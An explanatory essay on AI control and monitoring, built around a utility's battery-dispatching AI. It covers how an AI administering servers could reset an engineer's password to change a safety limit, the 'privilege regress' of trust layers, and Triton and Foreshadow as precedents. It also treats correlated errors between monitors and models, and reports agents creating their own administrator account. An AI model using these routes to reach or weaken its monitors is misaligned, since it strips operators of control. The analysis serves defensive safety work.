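The outside computer therefore needs an independent measurement to compare with the inside reading. If the dispatcher's sensor reports an order to charge at 0.5 megawatts but the current on the cable rises by the equivalent of 2 megawatts, either the sensor is wrong or something else has changed. The computer can halt charging until someone finds out which.

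No comparable instrument exists for an AI's reasoning or intentions. An operator can compare a probe's past scores with what the AI did next, but this works only after the AI has acted and only for harm that somebody has noticed.

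## When the AI administers the system that hosts its monitor

The locked cabinet on the neighbourhood's cable, described earlier, signs only safe orders, and the battery dispatcher has no account on its computer.

Now suppose the utility gives the dispatcher more of the IT work. It patches servers, restarts machines that stop responding, renews expiring credentials and writes software updates. The dispatcher has no account on the cabinet, but it may now be able to change the cabinet through the people and machines that maintain it.

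### Who can change the cabinet

| Power over the cabinet | Who holds it | How the dispatcher could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Update the software | A maintenance server that sends out updates | It patches that server |
| Change the 5-megawatt limit | An engineer with a password | It resets staff passwords |
| Restart the computer | A remote power switch | It restarts machines that stop responding |
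| Replace the signing key | A server that issues credentials | It renews expiring credentials |
| Supply electricity | The local grid | It runs the batteries that feed the grid after a storm |
| Write the code | The utility's programmers | They ask it to draft most of their code |

Only an engineer can change the limit, and she has to log in to do so. The dispatcher administers the account server that checks her password, so that staff who lock themselves out at night can get help. The dispatcher can therefore reset her password, log in as her and change the limit.

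The AI could also do this sort of damage by accident. If it is instructed to keep all software current, it might install an update to the cabinet's program that resets the limit to the factory setting of 10 megawatts.

Some of these gaps are cheap to close. A small backup battery inside the cabinet, for example, keeps the monitor running when the dispatcher has drained the large ones. But the utility has to find each gap first, and it may open a new one whenever it gives the dispatcher another job.

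### How much of this work AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code being merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written about 90 per cent of its own code. Such code normally includes the checks that decide which commands need a person's permission, though the company's 90 per cent figure doesn't separate the checks from the rest of the code.

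Anthropic is probably well ahead of most companies. Fortune also cites a study in *Science* that estimated that AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI that writes code does not necessarily control it, because a person may still review each change before it takes effect.

Review can miss a problem that builds up over many changes. Suppose ten updates to the cabinet each raise the limit by 2 per cent, each with a plausible reason. No single change looks alarming, but the limit ends up at about 6.1 megawatts:

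5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 6.1

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in their reconstruction of a typical AI developer, which they based on public documents. The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automatic tests of security settings, and sandboxes for coding agents in some detail, but don't name anyone who writes the policies these safeguards enforce. The only later check is code review, which covers one change at a time. The documents also name someone who can expand an AI's deployment but nobody who can shrink it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that people with these missing roles may exist inside the companies.

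Some researchers also want AI to take over factory administration. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) proposes an agent that writes the control software for a production line, installs it, monitors it and arranges repairs. In the demonstration, three coloured lights stood in for a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. Given a written description of the task, the agent wrote the program and ran it on a small computer without further human help.

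Liu and colleagues argue that this is safer than letting an AI drive the machinery directly, because the machinery still follows deterministic logic, which always gives the same output for the same input. But the agent writes that logic and can replace it. If the agent writes the wrong limit, the program will apply it every time. They acknowledge that ensuring that AI-written control software is correct remains a major unsolved problem, and suggest mathematical verification. Their demonstration is decent evidence that an agent can do the administrative work, but it involved only three lights, too few to show whether the agent would do it safely.

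An outsider can also exploit an AI that does administrative work, even when the AI has no harmful goal. Zou and colleagues describe a chain of agents that reviews and installs software. An attacker hides an instruction in a comment on a proposed change. The reviewing agent reads the comment and stores a corrupted summary, and another agent later relies on the summary and installs malicious code.

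Their AgentKernel, the checking layer described earlier, is meant to prevent this. They call its combination with an ordinary operating system an "AI-native OS". It has two anchors of trust: a remote registry that issues the agents' credentials and a local kernel that checks what the agents do. An agent that administered either one could undo much of the protection.

This danger became real in the July incident at OpenAI, when agents created their own administrator account although nobody had given them that role.

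### The privilege regress

Suppose the utility protects a gate program by running it under an account the dispatcher cannot use. The operating system enforces that separation, so whoever administers the operating system can remove the separation. Whoever administers the hypervisor can replace the operating system, and whoever updates the machine's firmware can replace the hypervisor. The firmware accepts only signed updates, so the holder of the signing key controls the firmware.

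The general argument has four steps:

1. A monitor is safe from an AI only if something prevents the AI from changing it.
2. Whoever can change that protection can also expose the monitor.
3. The protection therefore needs protection of its own, from a layer with more privilege.
4. There are only so many layers, so the chain must either lead back to something the AI controls or end in something that everyone trusts without a further monitor.

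This is the *privilege regress*, a problem of who has the power to change what, and it arises even if the monitor's verdicts are perfect. It differs from Sarma's regress, in which every monitor needs another monitor to check its verdict.

Protection is still possible despite the regress. All computer security ends in a root of trust, and people rely on such roots whenever they use a bank card. With an AI administrator, however, one agent may have a role at every layer, whereas a company would normally divide those roles among several people.

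Extra layers don't necessarily help. If the gate depends on six layers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that the AI could exploit, there is about a 6 per cent chance that at least one has such a flaw. A short chain of layers is usually better, and the easiest place to end it is at a component that nobody needs to change.

### Triton

If the last monitor in the chain is a separate safety controller, like the safety instrumented systems in industrial plants, it can still be compromised. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to take over the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

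The Triton attackers got into the company's office network first, then moved through the plant's control network to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)* describes how they gained remote access to a safety system workstation and reprogrammed the safety controllers. This gave them complete remote control of equipment meant to prevent explosions and toxic leaks.

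The controllers had a physical key switch on the front that determined whether anyone could reprogram them. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a report by the security company Dragos, which found that the switch was in "program" mode during the attack. Turning the key out of "program" mode and removing it would probably have blocked the installation, however skilled the attackers were. The plant had also connected the safety system to its operations network, against recommended practice.

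The attackers failed because bugs in their malware caused an anomaly that several of the controllers detected. The plant shut down automatically, and the investigation of the shutdown uncovered the malware. The refinery was out of operation for several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022). The controllers' self-checks and fail-safe design helped, but better-written malware might have stayed hidden until the plant needed an emergency shutdown.

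The safety controllers were separate machines running separate software, but their independence still depended on their maintenance connection. The attackers had to break into two networks to reach the workstation, whereas an AI that maintains a plant might already have an account on it.

The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and never connecting their workstations to any other network. Operators should see an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. If other software needs readings from the safety system, a one-way gateway can send them out without letting anything in. CISA adds that plants should not let vendors connect their own devices to the control network.

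The battery cabinet has to receive the dispatcher's orders, so a one-way gateway wouldn't work. The utility can instead separate the cabinet's operating connection from its maintenance connection. The operating connection would accept only a battery number and a power level, in a fixed format. To change the program or the limit, an engineer would have to open the cabinet, turn a key and plug in a cable.

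### Other places to end the chain

| Ending | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-function device | One limit holds, whatever any software does | Someone set it correctly, it still works, and the AI cannot have it altered |
| Separate safety controller | A fault in the main controller does not corrupt the safety program | The AI cannot reach its maintenance connection |
| Secure boot with attestation | The machine started with approved software, and an outsider can confirm this | The approved software is good, and the keys are safe |
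| Trusted execution environment | The machine's administrator cannot read or alter the protected program | The processor has no exploitable flaw |
| Keys held by people | Nobody can make a protected change without a person's approval | People understand what they approve, and the AI cannot obtain the keys |
| Chips that need a licence | Computing stops when renewals stop | The AI cannot defeat the chip, influence the issuer or find enough unlicensed chips |

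The relay on the cable is a fixed-function device with no network connection and no software to update. An engineer sets its limit by hand, so somebody has to visit it when the utility installs a thicker cable. It remains independent of the AI only if the AI cannot get someone to change it, for example by sending a technician a false work order.

*Secure boot* checks software as a machine starts, and attestation lets another machine confirm the result:

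1. The processor first runs a small program that the manufacturer has made unchangeable.
2. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. Each piece then checks the one after it.
3. Each piece also records a fingerprint of the next one in a protected part of the hardware.
4. A computer elsewhere sends a random number. A security chip signs the number together with the fingerprints, using a key that never leaves the chip.
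5. The other computer compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. The random number prevents the machine from sending an old answer again.

If the dispatcher administers the computer that holds the list, it can add its own software to the list. A start-up check also misses later changes. Triton altered the safety controllers' firmware in memory, which a check of the stored software would not have detected.

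Dobrin and Chmiel extend attestation to the whole history of their safety kernel, the gate described earlier. Signatures link its source code to the build, the build to the finished program, the program to the running copy, and that copy to each decision in the log. A background process raises an alarm if the running copy doesn't match the version the operator signed. But they don't claim the design can handle an AI that administers the host machine, the network checkpoints or the systems that hold the operator's keys.

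Signatures show where software came from but not whether it is safe. If an AI writes a subtle flaw into the monitor and a reviewer misses it, every signature in the chain will still be valid. The tools that turn source code into a program can also be compromised. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a back door to a login program. It also adds the same trick to any new compiler it builds, so the back door doesn't appear in the source code of either program. The utility should therefore build the cabinet's software on a machine that the dispatcher doesn't maintain.

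A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area inside a processor where a program can keep its code and data hidden even from the machine's administrator. It can hide a monitor's code and data from an AI administrator, but the AI can still stop the monitor, deny it processor time or control the data it receives. The monitor therefore has to fail closed, and someone other than the AI has to sign its inputs. In 2018, researchers used a processor flaw called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. An attacker with such a key could forge evidence that a protected program was running.

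People can hold the keys instead. In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, for example, the operator can keep them on a hardware token. This doesn't stop an operator from signing a malicious policy, though outsiders could detect it afterwards. Rules that require several people to sign are planned but not yet built.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, assume that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, could steal any key that an ordinary processor has handled. They propose "key-safes", separate hardware that would store every key, even those that are normally public, and also do the encryption.

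Protecting the signing key helps only if the engineer who holds it knows what she is signing. If the dispatcher writes 30 updates a week and each takes two hours to read properly, she needs 60 hours a week to review them and will probably start approving updates unread. If her approval covers only the cabinet's program and its limit, she may have two changes a year to review. She also needs a signing device with its own screen, because the dispatcher may maintain her laptop and could display one update while sending another for signature.

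Chip licensing acts on the AI's computing power instead of its monitor. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios. This applies the lease described earlier to hardware. It could stop undiscovered copies of an AI, as long as they run on chips that require a licence. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

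With 30-day licences, an AI could keep running for up to 30 days after the issuer decided to stop renewing. A one-day licence would stop it within a day, but an issuer that was offline for a day could then shut down hospitals' AI systems along with the dangerous one. For the dispatcher, the utility would still need a fallback controller, and would have to ensure that the fallback and the monitor didn't depend on the same licence.

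### Is there really no known solution?

If an AI can change every layer, including the root of trust, no monitor built on those layers can be secure against it. This follows from the privilege regress, however clever the AI is. At the other extreme, engineers know how to enforce a fixed limit on a cable with a device that the AI cannot reach. The disagreement is about cases in between, where the monitor needs frequent changes and judges more than one physical quantity.

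Wittkotter and Yampolskiy are optimistic about combining separation with outside keys. In their view, earlier proofs that nobody can control or contain a superintelligence assume that the protection is part of the AI's own code and that somebody has to predict the AI's behaviour. They argue that protection in the surrounding hardware avoids both assumptions. They propose watchdogs on the data bus, which connects a processor to its disks and network. One watchdog would compute the fingerprint of each program before it loads and block any that isn't on an approved list. The watchdog's own processor would store instructions and data separately, so that nothing it receives from the AI could run as a command.

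Wittkotter and Yampolskiy are right that a gate can block unknown software without predicting what the software would do. But somebody has to approve new software, and at a company where AI writes most of the code, that means judging a lot of AI-written code. Approved software can also do harm, as when the dispatcher drains the batteries at five o'clock. Their argument depends on the AI being unable to influence the hardware, the keys or the approvals, yet they concede that an AI could plant back doors while designing processors. They propose publishing the watchdog's design so that many experts can check it. That would help, but it wouldn't prove that the factory built the chip to that design.

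Carlucci and colleagues give reasons to think that separation is necessary but not sufficient. In their analysis, people can lose control of an AI gradually, without any single dramatic failure. Safeguards may be sound when a company introduces them, then weaken as policies drift, reviewers come to trust the AI and monitoring falls behind. This assumes that safeguards need continual change and that the AI helps make those changes or influences the people who do. Both assumptions seem true of AI companies now, but they are much less true of a relay that nobody touches for ten years.

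In the most pessimistic view, Yampolskiy (2023) argues in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI cannot be monitored even in principle. His argument relies on the demanding definition of monitorability discussed under detection. Under that definition, a monitor for a system with ten possible capabilities would have to pick the right one of 1,024 combinations for every input, before any of the capabilities appeared. He argues that no monitor can do this reliably, even one that is itself an AI.

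This view assumes that monitoring means predicting capabilities, which a gate like the cabinet doesn't have to do. Yampolskiy helped write the optimistic paper two years earlier, but that doesn't contradict this view, because the earlier paper is about restricting what an AI can reach rather than foreseeing what it can do.

His argument does weaken confidence in roots of trust. If nobody can predict an AI's capabilities, nobody can be sure that it won't find another flaw like Foreshadow. The risk is greatest for complicated roots that exchange a lot of data with the AI, such as a trusted execution environment, and smallest for a relay with no data connection.

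The middle position seems the best supported. Triton is evidence for it, because the plant had separate controllers and lost control of them through maintenance. AI companies provide some evidence too. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has patched, according to Axios. Axios also reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop an AI designed to evade them.

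"No known solution" is therefore too strong for the cabinet. The dispatcher can even draft the cabinet's software, as long as an engineer compares each new version with the original limit, builds it on a separate machine, signs it on her own device and installs it by hand. This is practical for the utility because the software changes only twice a year.

The forecasting monitor is supposed to detect at five o'clock that the batteries will be empty at seven. It may need new software and data every week, and the utility has assigned the maintenance of such systems to the dispatcher. Nobody knows how to give this monitor the same protection while the dispatcher maintains it. The utility can hire people to maintain it instead, or accept that the dispatcher may corrupt it and rely on the cabinet to limit the damage.

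## When the monitor shares evidence or training with the AI

Suppose the utility hires people to maintain the forecasting monitor and gives the battery dispatcher no access to it at all. The monitor can still make the same mistake as the dispatcher at the same moment, because the two may have something in common:

- *Sensor data.* Both read the household load from the same meter. If the meter shows 2 megawatts when the houses are drawing 4, both will conclude that the batteries can safely charge at 3, and the cable will carry 7.
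- *Training.* Engineers may have built both from the same *base model*, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular jobs, or trained both on the same records. If those records contain no heatwave, both will probably underestimate demand during one.
- *A written specification.* The utility's manual gives the cable's limit as 5 megawatts but might omit that the cable can carry only 4 on a very hot day. A dispatcher and a monitor that both follow the manual perfectly will then overload the cable together.

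Nobody has tampered with the monitor in any of these cases, and a second meter would not correct an error in the manual. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, warn that an AI sensor and its monitor may rely on the same satellite positioning or perform poorly in the same situations.

### The cost of a shared cause

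Suppose two monitors check every action, and each misses 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. An unsafe action gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, this happens to 0.25 per cent of unsafe actions:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Engineers often allow for shared causes with the *beta-factor model*. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it attributes a share β (beta) of each component's failures to a common cause and treats the remaining share, 1 − β, as independent. If 30 per cent of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, β is 0.3:

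- Both miss for the shared reason: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015
- Both miss for unrelated reasons: (0.7 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.0012
- Total: about 0.016, or 1.6 per cent

That is more than six times the figure for independent monitors, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The utility could try to improve it in several ways:

| Arrangement | Unsafe actions that every monitor misses |
|---|---|
| Two monitors, β = 0.3 | 1.6 per cent |
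| Add a third monitor with the same shared cause | 1.5 per cent |
| Keep two, but halve each one's misses to 2.5 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Keep two, but reduce β to 0.1 | 0.7 per cent |

A third monitor is almost useless here, because it misses the same 1.5 per cent as the other two.

Estimating β is difficult. For electronic hardware, engineers use a checklist of questions about design and operation. The utility could estimate β for two AI monitors by testing both on the same 2,000 unsafe actions. About 5 would get past both monitors if their misses were independent, and about 32 if β were 0.3. But this measures β only for the kinds of unsafe action in the test.

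Independence is even harder to confirm for very reliable monitors. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. If two monitors each missed one unsafe action in 10,000 and their misses were independent, both would miss the same action once in 100 million. Confirming that rate would take hundreds of millions of test actions.

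### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*N-version programming* is meant to make software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

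Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide, from a set of radar points, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already passed several million tests.

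Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding makes them differ in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. If so, a monitor could share a mistake with an AI even if the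 two had separate data and training.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They generated 69 programs using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry tests. In a million trials, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Others went wrong where the specification was ambiguous about how to measure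 an angle. Programs by different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A monitor based on a language model has to judge actions, not write programs, so shared errors in answering questions are more relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

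Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. Unfortunately, a utility would naturally choose an accurate monitor. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

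A monitor that can only allow or block an action has one way to be wrong about an unsafe action, so two wrong monitors always agree. The important measure is therefore how often they are wrong at the same time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8 per cent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

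This was about 2.5 times the rate that Chen predicted from how often pairs of models erred together. Pairs can't settle the matter, as a small example shows. Suppose three monitors each face four attacks:

| Attack | Missed by, in case one | Missed by, in case two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each monitor misses two attacks, and each pair of monitors has one missed attack in common. But in the first case one attack gets past all three monitors, and in the second none does. A utility with three monitors should therefore count the attacks that get past all three, not just those that get past each pair.

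All of these results come from exam questions. Monitors may share more or fewer of their misses on unsafe actions.

### Three approvals from one false reading

Solar panels feeding a local grid raise its voltage, so the operator sometimes limits their output. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, examined a gate that checks whether an AI agent's request to lift such limits is safe. The gate simulates the request and approves it if no voltage would exceed 105 per cent of its nominal value.

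The agent and the simulation both start from the output of a *state estimator*, a program that combines the available readings into an estimate of the whole network's state, rather than from the true voltages. If the estimated voltage is too low, the agent proposes too much power, the simulation predicts a safe voltage and the gate approves. Their agreement adds almost no evidence that the proposal is safe, because all three rely on the same estimate. The Simplex architecture likewise depends on its monitor having correct information about the system.

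Xia tested this on a simulated network with 26 solar systems, keeping the true state hidden from the gates. An attacker falsified the data that the solar systems sent through their manufacturers' cloud services. The gate tested for bad data by looking for readings that conflicted with the estimate. But few other readings bear on a solar system's output, so the estimate largely follows the false reading and there is little conflict to detect. The gate approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests, though it would have rejected 99 per cent of them without the attack.

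Xia's alternative adds two checks after the ordinary gate has approved:

1. The gate chooses four smart meters where it expects the request to raise the voltage most. It adds the expected rise to each meter's own reading, and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit.
2. It then carries out a quarter or half of the request as an *active probe*, and compares the change at the meters with the change the simulation predicted. If they differ too much, it rejects the rest and refers the case to a person.

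Suppose the false estimate is 103 per cent and the expected rise is 1.5 percentage points. The ordinary gate adds the two, gets 104.5 per cent and approves. If a smart meter reads 103.8 per cent, the new check adds the expected rise to that reading, gets 105.3 per cent and rejects.

The probe measures how the grid responds, so it can expose an error in the grid's records. For example, the records may put a solar system on the wrong phase (one of the three sets of wires that carry alternating current), which makes the simulation predict the voltage rise in the wrong place. A constant meter error doesn't matter, because it cancels when the gate subtracts the reading before the probe from the reading after it. But the probe can't expose the false solar data, because that data distorts the starting voltage and hardly affects the predicted change.

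| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase records | Safe requests rejected, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and bad-data test | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| The same, after asking the solar systems again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Probe added | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Smart meters added | 3% | 28% | 21% |
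| Smart meters and probe added | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Querying the solar systems again fails because the attacker repeats the lie. A wider safety margin of 1 per cent stopped more attacks but rejected every safe request. The smart meters do far better, but they share phase records with the simulation. The records that list a solar system on the wrong phase also list each meter's phase, so one mistake can corrupt both the prediction and the check.

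The operator also has to let the independent reading overrule the estimate. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator instead, the false data outweighed them. With both methods tuned for similar numbers of false rejections, the estimator approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 per cent for the direct check.

The new gate rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, but Xia had deliberately placed all of them within 1 per cent of the limit. It would almost never reject safe requests further from the limit. Reading the meters on demand takes minutes, which would be too slow for a dispatcher that sends orders every few seconds. The probe is also a real action, and when the phase records were wrong, it occasionally pushed the voltage over the limit itself. With more meters, fewer attacks get through, but false rejections increase. They rose from 11 per cent with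 one meter to 37 per cent with sixteen.

Attackers who knew the design did much better by reporting that the solar systems were already near full output. The simulation then predicted only a small rise, and the gate approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests. Xia prevented this by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set instead of from reported output. Attacks aimed at the corrected gate still got 20 per cent through, which is a better guide to how well it resists a determined attacker than the 3 per cent in the table.

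Xia then put three Claude models in the agent's place. Without a gate, they usually read the smart meters unprompted, and under the ordinary attacks none of their decisions broke the voltage limit. But a note saying that verification was not required led one model to approve two unsafe requests and another to approve one. The independent gate stopped all three. When Xia offered two of the models the gate as a tool, they used it in at least 93 per cent of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate itself had missed almost all of the remaining ones.

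The study is good evidence that a gate needs its own measurements, but the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other grids. It simulated a single network at fixed moments, and its author designed both the gate and the attacks.

### What each remedy leaves shared

| Remedy | What it makes independent | What it leaves shared |
|---|---|---|
| Different physical sensors | The measurement | Training, the specification, and records of what each sensor measures |
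| Non-AI rules | Training | Sensor data and the specification |
| Models from different developers | Some of the training | Public training text, sensor data and the specification |
| Voting | Nothing by itself | Any mistake that most of the voters make |
| Human review of a sample | The judgement, and the evidence if reviewers go back to the source | The specification, and any summary that the AI prepared |

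A different sensor helps most when it measures something closer to the harm. A second current meter on the cable would catch a fault in the first, but a thermometer there would also reveal overheating on the hot day when the manual's limit is too high.

Bloomfield and colleagues keep AI out of the monitor in their example because the monitor needs more assurance than the AI sensor does, and machine learning might make the monitor impossible to verify. This also means that the monitor and the sensor share no training. However, the utility would still want an AI monitor to predict when the batteries will run out.

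Buying the monitor from another developer gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public text, adapt common base models and use the same test suites. In one of Chen's comparisons, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a developer's model family and 0.46 across families, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors.

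In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared failures limit the benefit of voting. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

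Voting works well against mistakes that few of the voters make. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from their 48 programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. The groups that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs each, which suggests that at least two of their three programs had made the same mistake.

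Voting among language models that answer questions has had mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that three-model votes beat the average model but did not consistently beat their strongest member. But *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of different models overlapped little enough for voting to help in practice.

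In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the utility could let any single monitor block an action instead of requiring a majority. The substation watchdogs work the same way when any one of the three can raise the alarm. But false alarms would add up. If 15 monitors each independently blocked 1 per cent of safe actions, together they would block about 14 per cent.

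Human reviewers can find mistakes that every monitor shares, but only if they sample actions that every monitor approved, because a shared miss raises no alarm. If one approved action in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one unsafe action. Reviewing that sample at two minutes per action takes 100 hours, and by then the unsafe action has usually happened. Reviewers are therefore more useful for measuring shared misses than for preventing them. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend using verified answers to calibrate each AI judge separately for each model it judges. For the batteries, the reviewer should read the cable's meter and thermometer instead of the dispatcher's summary.

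## How to test a breaker, and what standards and law require

The relay on the neighbourhood's cable may go years without tripping. If it jams in March, the lights stay on, and nobody notices until the cable overloads in November. The relay's reliability therefore depends on both how well the manufacturer built it and how often somebody tests it.

### The chance of failure on demand

In *functional safety*, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, engineers rate a seldom-used device by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it won't act when needed. The most important failures are *dangerous undetected* ones, such as the jammed mechanism, which would stop the device from acting and give no sign beforehand. If the relay had instead lost power and raised an alarm, an engineer could have repaired it the same day.

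Suppose engineers test the relay every T hours and repair any fault they find. A fault is equally likely to start at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If λ (lambda) is the number of dangerous undetected failures per hour, then:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

For a relay with one such failure per million hours and a yearly test, this gives:

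0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

The relay would fail to trip in about one overload in 230. Monthly tests would reduce the figure to about 0.0004.

A test helps only with the faults it can reveal. Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of all faults, and the relay stays in service for ten years. The missed faults then remain hidden for five years on average, and the figure nearly doubles:

0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044 ≈ 0.0083

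The standard IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels*. It bases them on the chance of failure on demand for devices that have to act no more than once a year, and on failures per hour for devices in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
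| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

With yearly tests, the relay's figure falls within level 2. But the level applies to the whole chain of sensor, decision rule and actuator, so the utility has to add the figures for the other parts. The standard also sets rules for designing and checking the device, because design errors don't occur at random and so have no failure rate.

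### Why the figure doesn't carry over to an AI

The formula assumes that overloads occur independently of whether the relay is working. At 0.0044, the relay is out of action for an average of 38 hours a year, so an overload at a random moment will probably occur while it is working. An AI that wanted to exceed the limit, and could find out when the relay was broken, would wait until then. The relay would not stop that AI, even though the formula would still give 0.0044.

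Software gates have a further problem. If a bug makes a gate approve an order it should block, the gate will approve that order every time, whereas a worn contact fails only intermittently. How often the bug causes harm depends on how often the AI sends that order.

Safety analysts sometimes treat machine-learning errors as random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) assumes that a braking system's learned sign detector has the same chance of a miss on every image. Suppose the detector misses 10 per cent of images and the system needs to find the sign in three images out of five. The system overlooks about 0.9 per cent of signs if the misses are random, but 10 per cent if they all come from the same tenth of signs, perhaps the dirty ones. The paper states its assumption and describes the worst case as a detector that is consistently wrong.

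### No failures in 704 trials

Instead of calculating a failure rate, a tester can run many trials and count the failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the *rule of three* lets the tester be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. The rule works because, with a true failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n.

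ARYA Labs' safety kernel, the gate described earlier, refused all 704 forbidden changes in its main experiment:

3 ÷ 704 ≈ 0.43 per cent

That is almost the same as the relay's 0.44 per cent, but the kernel's limit holds only if future attempts resemble a random draw from the attacks its developers tried. The similar figures are therefore not enough to put both in level 2.

Suppose the gate has a flaw that one random attempt in 100,000 would hit. The chance of finding it in 704 random trials is about 0.7 per cent. An AI that found the flaw by reading the code or trying variations could then get through on every attempt. More random trials would lower the calculated limit without making the AI any less likely to do this.

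The limit also applies only to the versions tested. Carlucci and colleagues derive a requirement that safeguards match the AI's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. Replacing the model or giving it a new permission can therefore make earlier trials irrelevant.

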